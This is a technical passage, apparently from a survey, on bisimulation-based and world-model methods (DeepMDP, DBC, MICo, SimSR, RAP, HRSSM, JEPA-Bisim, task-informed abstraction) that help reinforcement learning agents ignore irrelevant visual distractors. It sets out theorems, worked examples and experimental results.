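Gelada and colleagues proved that small losses prevent the encoder from merging states with very different values. If L_R and L_P now stand for the largest losses over all states and actions, then for any two states s₁ and s₂ and any action a,

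|Q(s₁, a) − Q(s₂, a)| ≤ K ‖φ(s₁) − φ(s₂)‖ + 2(L_R + γK L_P)/(1 − γ).

Here Q gives the values of a policy that acts on the latent state. K is the most that the policy's value in the latent model can change per unit of latent distance. If both losses are 0 and two states have the same latent state, the right-hand side is 0, so their values must be equal.

The second term allows for model error. For example, if γ = 0.99, the transition loss is 0 and the reward model is off by at most 0.01, two states with the same latent state can still differ in value by up to 2. With rewards between 0 and 1, values can reach 100. The theorem also requires K to be finite. Gelada and colleagues ensure this for the best latent policy by assuming that small differences between latent states don't grow faster than discounting shrinks them, an assumption they describe as relatively strong.

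No agent can measure its largest error over every possible image. A second version of the theorem uses the average losses on the states that a policy visits, but its error term grows when the policy rarely visits either of the two states being compared. An agent may never see exactly the same camera image twice, so the guarantee for a particular pair of images is very weak unless the average losses are extremely small.

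A third DeepMDP theorem bounds the bisimulation distance between two states by a constant times the distance between their latent states, plus an error term that goes to zero as the losses do. A well-trained DeepMDP therefore can't give nearly the same latent state to two states that are far from bisimilar.

### What the theorems don't guarantee

These theorems set a minimum latent distance between states that differ in ways that matter. They don't limit how far apart the encoder can place equivalent states, so they don't require it to discard anything.

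For the robot on the dry floor, one encoder could output only the robot's position, and a second could output the position and the frame. Both allow perfect predictions of the reward and, because the frames alternate, of the next latent state. Their losses are zero, and every theorem applies to both, but the second encoder separates L0 from L1 even though the bisimulation distance between them is 0.

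DeepMDP's losses require a sufficient representation but not a minimal one, so an encoder that copies the whole image can also satisfy them. Gelada and colleagues note that their results still apply when φ leaves its input unchanged, in which case the DeepMDP is an ordinary model that predicts the next state. Ni and colleagues prove that an encoder that keeps enough information to predict rewards and the next observation also satisfies the conditions for self-prediction, as long as it can update its latent state from the previous one, the action and the new observation. A perfect world model that encoded every passing car would meet these conditions.

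Training might still push equivalent states together for reasons that the theorems leave out. To avoid estimating the Wasserstein distance, Gelada and colleagues assume in their experiments that transitions are deterministic, so the transition model outputs a single next latent state. The loss is then the distance between this prediction and the encoder's output for the actual next image. Encoding unpredictable background frames increases this loss at every step, so the pressure to leave the background out is probably strongest for shuffled frames and weakest for smooth video, as with Dreamer.

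Zhang and colleagues tried to train latent distances to equal bisimulation distances, instead of only bounding them from one side.

### Collapse when rewards are uninformative

If rewards are the same everywhere, all states are bisimilar. Ferns and colleagues give a small example in which setting the only positive reward to zero puts every state in one group. An encoder that outputs the same vector for every image then satisfies the definition, because actions don't affect the return.

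A sparse reward creates the same situation temporarily. Suppose a robot arm earns a reward only after it finishes stacking a tower. The true bisimulation distinguishes many positions of the blocks, because some are closer to a finished tower than others. But until the arm first succeeds, its experience is the same as in a world without rewards. An encoder trained to match bisimulation distances on that experience has no signal for distinguishing the blocks' positions, and without information about the blocks the arm is less likely to succeed.

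*Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) analyses this problem for metrics that compare states only under the current policy. When the policy's rewards barely vary, such a metric can shrink all distances towards zero, which can hinder the search for a better policy. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) proposes replacing the difference between observed rewards with the difference between predicted ones. Its proof assumes that the predictions contain some random error, which keeps the average distances above zero even where the true reward is always zero. This prevents complete collapse, but distances caused by prediction errors may not reflect anything the task depends on.

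DeepMDP can collapse to a constant latent state even when rewards are informative, because a constant state is trivial to predict and only the reward loss counteracts this solution. How easily training collapses depends on the transition loss, which compares the predicted latent state with the encoder's output for the next image. Training can reduce this error by improving the prediction or by making the encoder's outputs all alike.

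Many later methods block the second route with a stop-gradient, which treats the encoder's output for the next image as a fixed target during each update. Ni and colleagues list DeepMDP among the methods without this safeguard. For linear encoders and transition models, they prove that a stop-gradient preserves the encoder's initial variety of features when self-prediction is the only training signal. They also tested neural networks on simulated robots, with a latent state of 50 numbers. Without a stop-gradient, the number of independent directions in which the latent states varied fell from 50 to far fewer, and returns fell too. The loss of variety was smaller with a stop-gradient. Although a stop-gradient protects against collapse, it doesn't select for relevant features.

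### Four identical tracks

Gelada and colleagues first tested DeepMDP in DonutWorld, a simple environment in which a dot moves around a circular track. The reward for each step is the angle that the dot travels clockwise. The dot moves fastest near the middle of the track, so both of its coordinates matter. Each observation is a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels, which the encoder compresses to two numbers. The researchers trained the encoder and models on states and actions drawn uniformly from the environment, with no agent learning to act.

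Distances between DeepMDP's latent states closely matched distances between positions on the track. For comparison, the researchers trained an autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its input. Its reconstructions were almost perfect, but its latent distances were less meaningful.

A second version of the environment has four identical tracks side by side. The dot starts on a random track and can't cross to another. Rewards and movement don't depend on which track it is on, so corresponding points on the four tracks are bisimilar. DeepMDP gave such points nearly the same latent state, although its theorems don't require this.

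This is the clearest evidence in the paper that training with these losses can remove a distractor. A likely explanation is that the encoder's outputs have to lie between 0 and 1, and a penalty discourages the reward and transition models from changing steeply. If the encoder kept the four tracks apart, it would have to squeeze each one into a smaller area, where the models would need to change more steeply. Merging the tracks gives the single shared track more room. The distractor's unpredictability can't explain the result, because the track never changes during an episode and so is trivial to predict. A simple shortage of dimensions can't explain it either, since two coordinates are enough to give the dot's position across all four tracks.

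If this explanation is right, the result depends on restrictions that the losses alone don't include. The evidence also consists of heatmaps of latent distances, which show that the latent state varies little with the track. The researchers didn't train a probe to test whether the small remaining differences still identify the track.

The training curves show the two losses competing. Early on, the latent states shrank towards zero, which made the transitions easy to predict and the rewards hard to predict. After a few thousand training steps, the encoder learned a representation that worked for both. Gelada and colleagues warn that recovering from this early collapse is much harder in more complex environments.

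### Atari and the reconstruction loss

Their larger experiment used 60 Atari games. They started with C51, a model-free agent that predicts a probability distribution over returns instead of only the average, and added the two DeepMDP losses as extra training signals for the agent's encoder. C51's value signal also continued to train the encoder.

Over three runs per game, the agent with the DeepMDP losses scored higher than plain C51 in 44 games, lower in 14 and the same in 2. With these losses, the best average score rose from 1,125 to 1,982 in Asteroids but fell from 73,943 to 37,854 in Elevator Action. Gelada and colleagues use Asteroids to illustrate bisimilar states, because the colours of the asteroids vary at random without affecting the game. They measured only the score, so the improvement doesn't show that the encoder learned to ignore colour.

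The latent state in these experiments was also large, containing 7,744 numbers compared with 28,224 in the encoder's four-frame input. A latent state of that size gives the encoder little reason to drop harmless details, so the Atari results are better evidence that DeepMDP's losses help an agent learn than that they remove irrelevant information.

The transition loss seems to have done most of the work. In a further test, using it without the reward loss matched the performance of both together, while using only the reward loss caused performance in Seaquest to crash. Ni and colleagues later gave a theoretical reason why a separate reward model may be unnecessary. If the latent state gives the correct optimal values and predicts its own successor, the expected reward is already available as

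r = Q(z, a) − γ E[maxₐ′ Q(z′, a′)],

where z is the current latent state, z′ is the next one and E stands for an average over the possible next states. An agent that learns accurate values therefore already supplies the information that a reward model would add.

The 60-game Atari comparison didn't use reconstruction. When Gelada and colleagues replaced the transition loss with a loss for reconstructing the current frame or predicting the next frame, the agent did worse. They attribute this to the irrelevant detail that such losses force into the representation.

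But reconstruction became necessary when the researchers trained the encoder with only the reward and transition losses, without any signal from C51. The latent states collapsed to zero. Larger training batches, which contained a greater variety of rewards, didn't solve the problem. Performance recovered only when the researchers added a reconstruction loss, and even then it merely matched a baseline with an untrained, random encoder. On Atari, the two DeepMDP losses worked well only alongside a value signal.

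### Adding random numbers to the observation

Neither DonutWorld nor Atari includes an added distractor that changes during an episode. Ni and colleagues tested a simplified relative of DeepMDP with such distractors. This simplified method combines a value signal with self-prediction and has no reward model. The simulated robots received measurements of their own bodies instead of images. The researchers added between 16 and 256 random numbers to each observation and drew new ones at every step.

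The researchers compared three versions of the same agent. One learned only from value, one also predicted its next latent state, and one predicted its next full observation instead. As the number of distractors grew, the agent that predicted observations got worse much faster than the one that predicted latent states. The agent that learned only from value did worst, which surprised the researchers because it never had to predict the distractors. On Ant, a four-legged robot, all three did badly with 128 random numbers as distractors.

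In theory, the value-only agent's encoder is free to discard the most information. Its poor results suggest that freedom to ignore features is less useful than a training signal that helps find the relevant ones. Because the random numbers are unpredictable, a coherent video would be a harder test of self-prediction.

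## Deep bisimulation for control: matching latent distances to differences in behaviour

DeepMDP's losses allow an encoder to represent equivalent states differently. In deep bisimulation for control (DBC), Zhang and colleagues aim to prevent this by training the encoder so that the distance between two latent states equals the bisimulation distance between the corresponding observations. Equivalent observations should then map to the same latent state.

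The original metric compares two states under whichever action makes them differ most. Finding that action is impractical when actions are continuous, as with the cheetah's six control signals. DBC instead builds on an on-policy metric, which Pablo Samuel Castro introduced in 2020. It compares only what happens when the current policy π chooses the actions:

d_π(s_i, s_j) = |r_i − r_j| + γ W₁(P_π(· | s_i), P_π(· | s_j)).

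Here r_i and r_j are the average rewards under π, and P_π gives the probabilities of the next state under π. The reward term no longer has the factor 1 − c, so distances are on a larger scale. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, they can reach 100 instead of 1.

### One round of training

DBC draws 128 stored transitions at random, each with an image, an action, a reward and the next image. It shuffles a copy of this batch so that every transition gets a random partner. The encoder turns the two images of each pair into latent states z_i and z_j, which contain 50 numbers each. A dynamics model then predicts a Gaussian distribution over the next latent state for each. The encoder's loss is

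J = ( ‖z_i − z_j‖₁ − |r_i − r_j| − γ W₂(P̂(· | z̄_i, a_i), P̂(· | z̄_j, a_j)) )².

The first term is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. The other two terms form the target. The bars over z mark a stop-gradient, which holds the target fixed during each update.

W₂ is a variant of the Wasserstein distance that squares the shipping distances before averaging and takes the square root at the end. Zhang and colleagues chose it because it has a simple formula for two Gaussians with means μ and covariance matrices Σ:

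W₂² = ‖μ_i − μ_j‖₂² + ‖Σ_i^{1/2} − Σ_j^{1/2}‖_F².

The first part is the squared straight-line distance between the means. The second is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two matrix square roots. If the model treats each latent number as independent, these entries are standard deviations. DBC can compute both parts directly, so it never has to solve a transport problem.

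After each action, the agent trains the SAC actor and critic, then the encoder on J, and finally the dynamics model to predict the encoding of the next image. Combining these three updates into a single loss made training less stable. The last update also adjusts the encoder, so DBC includes self-prediction. According to Luo and colleagues, DBC's code also includes reward prediction, which makes DBC close to a DeepMDP agent with an extra loss on distances.

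### A worked example

Suppose the latent state has only two numbers. One image shows the cheetah running at 5 metres per second, for a reward of 0.5, and the other shows it at 3 metres per second, for a reward of 0.3. The encoder outputs (0.8, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.5), which are 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 apart. The dynamics model predicts next latent states with means (0.5, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6) and equal standard deviations. The means are √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 apart, so the target is

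0.2 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.695.

The latent states are 0.205 too far apart, the loss is about 0.042, and the update moves them closer together.

Suppose two images show the cheetah in the same pose in front of different traffic, so their rewards are equal. If the encoder represents the traffic in one latent number, which differs by x between the images, and the dynamics model predicts that this difference will persist, the target distance is 0.99x. The latent distance x matches this target only when x = 0. DBC's loss therefore penalises an encoder for keeping a predictable background, whereas DeepMDP's losses do not.

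But the penalty is only 0.0001 at x = 1, and even if the encoder matched its target exactly after every update, the difference would take about 69 updates to halve. Random background frames give a much stronger signal. The model can't predict the next frame, so its two predictions coincide and the target drops to 0 immediately. Smooth video is therefore probably harder to remove than random frames, as with Dreamer and DeepMDP.

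### The value bound

Zhang and colleagues also bound how much value an agent can lose by merging similar states. They return to the metric with weights 1 − c and c, where distances lie between 0 and 1. Suppose one groups latent states into neighbourhoods of radius ε, and let L be the largest error in any latent distance. The optimal values before and after grouping then differ by at most

(2ε + 2L) / ((1 − γ)(1 − c)).

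With γ = c = 0.99, a perfect encoder and ε = 0.01, the bound is 200, twice the largest possible value, so it guarantees nothing. The bound guarantees an error of at most 10 only if ε + L is at most 0.0005.

The result requires c to be at least γ and relies on the block assumption. It also assumes that training has a fixed metric to converge to, which Zhang and colleagues prove exists if the policy improves continuously. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, by Mete Kemertas and Tristan Aumentado-Armstrong, argues that assuming continuous improvement may be too strong, because the policy acts on the encoder's output and a bad encoder can stop it from improving. The practical loss also differs from the theory because it uses W₂ instead of W₁, measures current states with one kind of distance and predicted states with another, and relies on learned dynamics. Earlier proofs that a unique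 metric exists don't cover these changes.

### Plain backgrounds, drifting circles and video

The original experiments used nine Control Suite tasks, with ten runs of each. Zhang and colleagues compared DBC with DeepMDP and with SLAC, an agent that learns a world model by reconstructing images. They also built two variants of DBC, one that replaced the bisimulation loss with a reconstruction loss and another that replaced it with a contrastive loss.

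On plain backgrounds, SLAC generally did best. When coloured circles drifted behind the robot without colliding, DBC's performance held steady while the other methods began to decline. With Kinetics videos in the background, DBC did substantially better than the alternatives. When the paper appeared in 2021, these results were strong evidence that an agent could learn from images without a decoder and cope with natural video.

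In another test, the researchers trained DBC with circles in the background and evaluated it on unseen video backgrounds. They compared its progress with that of an agent trained on video and concluded that the encoder had learned to ignore the background, whatever it contained. The test measured only returns, so it does not fully establish that conclusion.

Zhang and colleagues also plotted the latent states using t-SNE, a technique that draws long lists of numbers as points on a plane while trying to keep neighbours together. Nearby points represented images of the robot in similar poses in front of very different backgrounds, which an encoder trained by reconstruction placed far apart. When they averaged ten neighbouring images, the robot stayed sharp and the background blurred. This is evidence that pose influences DBC's latent distances more than background does. However, the latent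 states could still contain a smaller, consistent trace of the background that doesn't change which points are neighbours.

The researchers also reused a fixed encoder for tasks with related rewards, but those tasks depended on the same parts of the robot's body.

### Driving on a simulated highway

For a more realistic test, they used CARLA, a driving simulator. The agent had 1,000 time steps to drive as far as possible along a figure-of-eight highway with 20 other vehicles. Five cameras on the roof gave it a 300-degree view, including clouds, buildings and shadows that changed with the time of day. The reward at each step was

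progress along the road in metres − 0.0001 × collision impulse − |steering|,

where the impulse is in newton-seconds and steering ranges from −1 to 1. The results below are averages over 100 episodes after 100,000 training steps. The learning curves came from three runs.

| | SAC | DeepMDP | DBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes (100 m) | 12% | 17% | 24% |
| Distance driven | 123 m | 107 m | 179 m |
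| Crash intensity | 4,604 | 1,958 | 2,673 |
| Average steering | 16.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Average braking | 1.3% | 4.3% | 1.6% |

DBC drove furthest and steered least, but it crashed harder than DeepMDP. This is unsurprising, because the penalty for a collision of 10,000 newton-seconds only cancels the reward for one metre of progress, so an agent can crash quite hard and still score well. A metric built on this reward also counts such collisions as small differences between states.

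SAC did surprisingly well for an agent with no separate method of learning a representation. The reconstruction and contrastive variants did poorly. Even DBC failed in about three-quarters of episodes, so these results are more useful for ranking the methods than for showing that any of them solved the task.

### When the policy reacts to the distractor

In an exogenous block MDP, the original metric gives a distance of 0 to any two observations that share a task state. Luo and colleagues prove that the on-policy metric does the same if the policy gives each action the same probability for both observations. The on-policy metric's weakness is that the distance can be positive if the policy reacts to the distractor, even when the policy is optimal.

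For example, suppose a robot can collect a reward of 0.9 now or a reward of 1 one step later, with no rewards after that. With γ = 0.9, the two choices are equally good, so a policy can be optimal even if it takes the early reward when a lorry is on the screen and the later one when the road is empty. The rewards then differ by 0.9 at the first step and by 1 at the second, so the on-policy distance between the two images is 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. The lorry counts as relevant under this metric only because the policy responds to it.

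This makes DBC's target partly circular. The policy can't react to the lorry if the encoder already ignores it, so the correct distance is 0. But if the encoder represents the lorry, the policy may react to it, and the loss can then train the encoder to keep the images apart.

Another mismatch is that DBC takes its rewards from stored experience collected by earlier policies, whereas the metric should use average rewards under the current policy. The distances DBC learns therefore don't correspond exactly to any single policy.

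### Distances that explode or collapse

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong identified two ways DBC's latent space can fail. The first is explosion, in which latent distances keep growing. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no true distance can exceed 100, but a learned dynamics model can predict latent states outside the encoder's range. If the model predicts that two states will move further apart than they are now, the target exceeds the current distance. The encoder then spreads its outputs, which can make the next predictions spread further and repeat the cycle.

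They observed this in Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, after shrinking the range of rewarded angles to 1% of its usual size. DBC's latent states grew until training diverged. The remedy is to shorten any latent state or prediction whose length exceeds half the maximum distance. With this constraint, the agent reached the maximum return.

The second failure is the collapse that occurs when the policy's rewards barely vary. For deterministic transitions and a settled distribution of states, the average distance between states under the on-policy metric is exactly

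average reward difference / (1 − γ).

The original metric is less vulnerable, because it also considers actions that the policy never takes.

To counter this, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong add an intrinsic reward, which is a capped bonus for reaching states that the dynamics model predicts badly. They also add inverse dynamics, the action-guessing signal that StarWM uses. Both may weaken the selectivity that makes bisimulation attractive. Inverse dynamics can preserve things that the agent controls but that don't affect its reward. If an unpredictable distractor remains in the latent state, the agent can receive the bonus for encountering it, which makes the distractor relevant to the reward that the agent is now maximising.

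The additions nevertheless helped in practice. The researchers added random numbers to the observations in the sparse Cartpole task, up to twice as many as the real measurements, and ran each version ten times. DBC struggled with or without the noise. SAC solved the task only without noise, while the constrained agent with intrinsic rewards solved it in both cases. In Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, every method without intrinsic rewards scored near zero. DBC was unstable with intrinsic rewards alone and succeeded only when it also had the constraint on length.

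They also ran tests with image inputs in Cheetah Run and a sparse version of Cartpole Swingup, with five runs each. The improved agent beat DBC on both tasks, with and without video. It was roughly level with SAC without video and learned only slightly faster than SAC with video.

Results were also surprisingly strong when the metric gave the future less weight than the agent's discounting did. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong link high weights to unstable latent states. A lower weight may also help because, by the earlier arithmetic, a weight of 0.5 halves a persistent background difference at every matched update instead of shrinking it by 1%.

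They warn that removing information the agent treats as irrelevant could lead to unsafe decisions in unfamiliar situations.

### The published formula and the code

Luo and colleagues found that DBC's code uses a Huber distance instead of the L1 distance given in the paper. The Huber distance between two numbers is half their squared difference when they are less than 1 apart, and their absolute difference minus one half otherwise. The code doesn't apply the Huber distance to the predicted next states.

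This changes what happens to a persistent background difference. Suppose two latent states differ by 0.2 in one number, and the model predicts that the difference will continue. Apart from a scaling factor common to both, the code computes the current distance as 0.02 and the target as 0.198. The update therefore pushes the states apart, although the published formula would pull them together. The current distance doesn't reach the target until the difference grows to 50. The version by Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong uses Huber distances for both, which restores the pull towards zero. How much this matters in training can't be determined from the formulas alone, because other losses also shape the encoder.

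DBC's standing has fallen since 2021. It did worst of the seven methods that Luo and colleagues compared in 2025, while SAC and DeepMDP did well. Its main legacy is the idea of training latent distances directly, which later methods have kept while changing most of the details.

### MICo, SimSR and RAP

*MICo* (2021) avoids both the transport problem and the dynamics model. It draws one next state for each of the two current states, independently, and uses the distance between them:

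u(s_i, s_j) = |r_i − r_j| + γ E[u(s_i′, s_j′)].

The agent can estimate this from stored transitions, but a state can be at a positive distance from itself. On the slippery floor, two attempts to move from L1 end on opposite sides of the room half the time, so the average distance between their outcomes is above 0. For the same reason, two images with the same task state can have a positive distance even if the policy ignores the background. MICo's latent distance combines the lengths of the two latent states with the angle between them, so it can represent these self-distances. Several existing agents performed strongly on Atari games with MICo added. Like DeepMDP's Atari scores, these results are evidence of better learning, but they don't show that the method removes distractors.

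SimSR, which Zang, Li and Wang introduced in 2022, keeps MICo's independent samples but draws the next latent states from a learned model. It scales every latent state to length 1 and measures distance as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. This rules out explosion but caps distances at 2, and Luo and colleagues point out that the true distances may be larger.

RAP, published by Chen and Pan in the same year, corrects a bias in the reward term. Suppose a policy chooses equally often between an action worth 0 and an action worth 1. Two images of the same state then have the same average reward, but the difference between two sampled rewards is 1 half the time. RAP estimates the gap between average rewards as

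√( E[(r_i − r_j)²] − Var(r_i) − Var(r_j) ).

In the example, this is √(0.5 − 0.25 − 0.25) = 0, as it should be. A separate network estimates the variances.

Luo and colleagues found that RAP performed best of the seven methods on image tasks and SimSR performed best when agents received numerical measurements, but neither result is clear evidence that metric learning helps. RAP's standard settings multiply the angle in its latent distance by one millionth, which Luo and colleagues say almost disables metric learning. SimSR's success on noisy measurements depended heavily on its self-prediction loss.

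### A hybrid world model

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) brought the idea into DreamerV3 in *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models*. They removed the decoder and built a hybrid recurrent state-space model (HRSSM) with two branches. One branch receives video with half its content masked by random blocks, each 10 by 10 pixels and four frames long. The other receives the full video, and its weights slowly follow those of the first branch.

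Training makes the latent state from the masked video match the one from the full video. A bisimulation loss compares latent states from different moments, using cosine distance, rewards and sampled next states. The model also keeps Dreamer's losses for predicting rewards and latent dynamics.

The researchers argue that bisimulation alone may leave noise in the latent state, because a learned dynamics model isn't guaranteed to satisfy the conditions for convergence. In their numerical example, two states containing noise seem to satisfy the bisimulation equation almost exactly. But the example uses cosine similarity where the method uses cosine distance. With cosine distance, the error is about 0.059, above their tolerance of 0.01. The noise is also identical in the two states, so the example doesn't test whether the encoder would ignore a change in it. A better reason to expect some noise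 to survive is that DBC penalises a persistent background very little.

With greyscale video behind Control Suite robots, HRSSM outperformed most of the alternatives, including DBC and SimSR. It did slightly worse than DeepMDP and another world model, RePo, on Cartpole Swingup, possibly because the random blocks sometimes hid the thin pole. On Realistic ManiSkill, it scored as follows after 100,000 training steps:

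| Task | HRSSM | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Lift Cube | 284 ± 85 | 274 ± 173 (task-informed abstraction) |
| Turn Faucet | 278 ± 97 | 138 ± 83 (DreamerV3) |

The lead is large on Turn Faucet but negligible on Lift Cube given the variation between runs. Removing either the masking branch or the bisimulation loss lowered returns on the Control Suite tasks with video. Bisimulation therefore contributed to the result, although Sun and colleagues measured only returns in this comparison.

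### Bisimulation without rewards

*JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different kind of agent, a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns by predicting future latent states instead of images. DINO-WM, a world model of this type, uses visual features from DINOv2, a large network pretrained on other images. It plans by searching for actions whose predicted outcome resembles an image of the goal. Like other forms of self-prediction, JEPA training does not discourage the model from representing a static background.

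JEPA-Bisim adds an encoder that reduces each of 196 image patches from 384 numbers to 32. Its distance loss resembles DBC's but has no reward term, so the target is γ times the distance between the predicted next states. Taken alone, this equation has only one bounded solution, in which every distance is 0. The information the encoder keeps therefore depends on the other parts of training.

One of those parts is a penalty that forces the latent states to vary. Toso and colleagues noticed that the direction of greatest variation in the pretrained features mostly reflected the background. After an initial phase of training, they exempt that direction from the penalty so that the encoder can remove the variation along it. This assumes that the irrelevant content lies along that direction, so the method has no general way to distinguish objects that matter to the agent's goal from unrewarded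 objects that the agent can move.

The researchers tested each model on 50 pairs of starting points and goals, changing the background only after training. In PointMaze, where a ball has to reach a target, JEPA-Bisim succeeded 78% of the time on the original background and DINO-WM 80%. Over five visual changes, DINO-WM's success rate fell by an average of 21.5% relative to its original level, while JEPA-Bisim's rose by 3.1%. Training DINO-WM on varied backgrounds reduced this drop to 7.8%. The outcome of a single episode changes JEPA-Bisim's success rate by about 2.6% in relative terms, so its improvement is probably due to chance, but the gap between it and ordinary DINO-WM is much larger.

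In PushT, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. With only 1,000 training samples, JEPA-Bisim succeeded 36% of the time on the original background, compared with 48% for DINO-WM. Under the visual changes, JEPA-Bisim's success rate fell by an average of 7.8%, compared with 47.6% for DINO-WM, so it did better on the altered scenes.

The pretrained features were essential to this robustness. When Toso and colleagues trained the visual encoder from scratch in PointMaze, the success rate was 68% on the original background and fell by an average of 29.4% when the scene changed. This drop was larger than that of DINO-WM without a bisimulation loss.

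## Task-informed abstraction: one model for the task, one for everything else

Deep bisimulation for control drops the decoder because redrawing the image forces the latent state to encode the background. Fu and colleagues kept the decoder and trained a second world model to account for the background. Their method, task-informed abstraction (TIA), builds on Dreamer.

Fu and colleagues argue that the usual training signals capture either too much or too little. Reconstruction captures the whole image, while reward prediction can miss features the agent needs, such as a humanoid's full pose. They argue that bisimulation has the same weakness as reward prediction, because rewards are its only supervision. Inverse dynamics can also miss needed features. When an arm pushes an object, the agent controls both, but features of the arm are much easier to learn than features of the object.

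Dreamer already trains on a weighted sum of reconstruction and reward-prediction losses. Its poor returns with video backgrounds suggested to Fu et al. that this sum isn't enough, so they kept both losses but applied them to different parts of the latent state.

### A state in two parts

TIA divides the state into a task part s⁺ and a distractor part s⁻. It makes four assumptions:

- The image depends on both parts.
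- The reward depends only on s⁺.
- The mutual information between the current reward and s⁻ is zero.
- The two parts evolve separately, so p(s′ | s, a) = p(s⁺′ | s⁺, a) p(s⁻′ | s⁻, a).

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero only if they are statistically independent. This makes the third assumption stronger than the second. For example, a clock in the background has no effect on the cheetah's speed. But if the cheetah starts every episode from a standstill, a clock reading near zero predicts a low reward, so the clock satisfies the second assumption but not the third.

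The third assumption covers only the current reward. The fourth protects features that matter later, because it doesn't let anything in s⁻ influence s⁺.

Unlike the noise in an exogenous block MDP, s⁻ can depend on the agent's actions, but it can't depend on s⁺. When a walking robot knocks over an object, the object's motion depends on the robot's position, so the assumptions put the object in s⁺ even though it never affects the reward. Fu and colleagues expect the trained system to be somewhat looser. They think features that interact weakly with the task, for instance by hiding part of it, can go into the distractor model, while features that collide with task objects will end up in the task model.

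### Two world models and a mask

TIA trains two of Dreamer's recurrent world models on the same images and actions. The task model computes s⁺ and the distractor model computes s⁻. Each model has a decoder that outputs a full image and three extra numbers per pixel. A small network layer turns the six extra numbers into a mask M, which has one value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The mask blends the two images into one reconstruction,

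ô = M ⊙ ô⁺ + (1 − M) ⊙ ô⁻,

where ⊙ stands for multiplication pixel by pixel. If M is 0.9 at some pixel, the task decoder outputs a brightness of 0.8 and the distractor decoder outputs 0.3, the result is 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75.

Ideally, M is close to 1 on the cheetah and close to 0 on the traffic. The task decoder can then output anything in the background without increasing the error, so the task model no longer needs to encode the traffic. But the mask applies only to the decoders' outputs, so the task model's encoder still receives the whole image.

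At each time step, the task model maximises

J_T = ln q(o | s⁺, s⁻) + ln q(r | s⁺) − β KL⁺,

and the distractor model maximises

J_S = ln q(o | s⁺, s⁻) + λ_O ln q(o | s⁻) − λ_R max_q ln q(r | s⁻) − β KL⁻.

Here o is the image, r is the reward and q stands for the predictions of the learned networks. The first term in both lines measures the accuracy of the blended reconstruction, so both models are trained to improve it. The KL terms are Dreamer's penalty on unpredictable information, applied to each model separately. The task model's objective is therefore the same as Dreamer's, except that the other model helps reconstruct the image. The agent trains its policy only on sequences imagined by the task model.

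### The adversary and the second reconstruction

The term weighted by λ_R keeps reward information out of the distractor model. It uses a small network, the adversary, to predict the reward from s⁻. TIA first trains the adversary for several steps to predict the reward as accurately as possible, then adjusts the distractor model to make those predictions worse. If s⁻ encodes the cheetah's speed, the adversary can use the speed to predict the reward, so training pushes that information out of s⁻.

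The adversary also fails if the distractor model encodes nothing. The task model could then redraw the whole image by itself, as in Dreamer. To prevent this, Fu and colleagues added another decoder that redraws the entire image from s⁻ alone, and the term weighted by λ_O rewards its accuracy. This term pushes the distractor model to encode the traffic, but it also pushes it to encode the cheetah, and only the adversary counteracts that second effect.

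### When one model takes over

Training can fail in two ways, depending on the balance between the two weights. In the first, the distractor model takes over the reconstruction and the task model no longer captures the robot. The policy then acts almost at random and collects almost random rewards, which give the adversary little to predict. The adversary therefore can't remove information about the robot from the distractor model, and the failure sustains itself. Raising λ_R or lowering λ_O corrects this.

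In the second case, the task model captures everything and the distractor model goes unused. TIA then performs like Dreamer with a smaller network. Raising λ_O fixes this.

The first failure is most likely early in training, when a new policy earns sparse and noisy rewards. Fu and colleagues suggest starting with a large λ_R and raising λ_O slowly. They also expect TIA to do worse when rewards are very sparse, though they didn't test this. Bisimulation also has difficulty with sparse rewards.

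They used the following weights:

| Environment | λ_R | λ_O |
|---|---|---|
| ManyWorld, one distractor | 600 | 2 |
| ManyWorld, two distractors | 150 | 2 |
| Walker tasks | 20,000 | 0.25 |
| Reacher Easy | 20,000 | 1 |
| Cheetah Run | 20,000 | 1.5 |
| Hopper tasks | 30,000 | 2 |
| Finger Spin | 30,000 | 2.5 |
| All Atari games | 2,000 | 1 |

Fu and colleagues chose λ_R to make the adversarial term similar in size to the reconstruction loss, so λ_R varies mostly with image size. They tuned λ_O to stabilise training, and it varies tenfold among control tasks with images of the same size. Because the right λ_O depends on the task, choosing it for TIA requires some outside knowledge of how much the distractor model should explain.

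### Blocks, robots and Atari games

The first experiments used ManyWorld, a simulated environment that Fu and colleagues built. The agent moves a blue block to a goal marked by a translucent red sphere, while other coloured blocks act as distractors. The blocks can hide one another but can't collide. Dreamer's reconstructions sometimes showed a yellow distractor in place of the blue block, whereas TIA's task model showed only the blue block and the goal. With one distractor, Dreamer's return was 243 and TIA's was 246. With two, Dreamer's return fell to 217 while TIA's stayed at 246.

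They then put greyscale driving videos behind Control Suite robots and trained each agent five times. To keep the comparison fair, they gave TIA's two models together as many parameters as Dreamer's single one. The average returns and standard deviations were:

| Task | Dreamer | TIA |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper Stand | 184 ± 162 | 596 ± 234 |
| Walker Run | 520 ± 84 | 625 ± 65 |
| Cheetah Run | 326 ± 97 | 557 ± 168 |

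TIA also did better than DeepMDP, deep bisimulation for control and a version of Dreamer that replaced the decoder with inverse dynamics. The p-values against Dreamer were 0.014 for Hopper, 0.052 for Walker and 0.061 for Cheetah, so only the Hopper result passes the usual threshold of 0.05. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the variation to the videos. There were 737 clips but only 1,000 episodes per run, so the agents kept meeting unfamiliar backgrounds. When they repeated Cheetah Run with 16 clips, the results varied much less and TIA's lead was clear. TIA's lead also held at all three network sizes in the experiment that first showed the background competing with the cheetah.

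TIA's benefits varied across seven further tasks. It helped on Hopper Hop and Reacher Easy, but there was little to improve on Walker Stand and Walker Walk, where video barely reduced Dreamer's performance. Cartpole Swingup and Cup Catch remained very hard, which Fu and colleagues attribute to small objects and information missing from the image.

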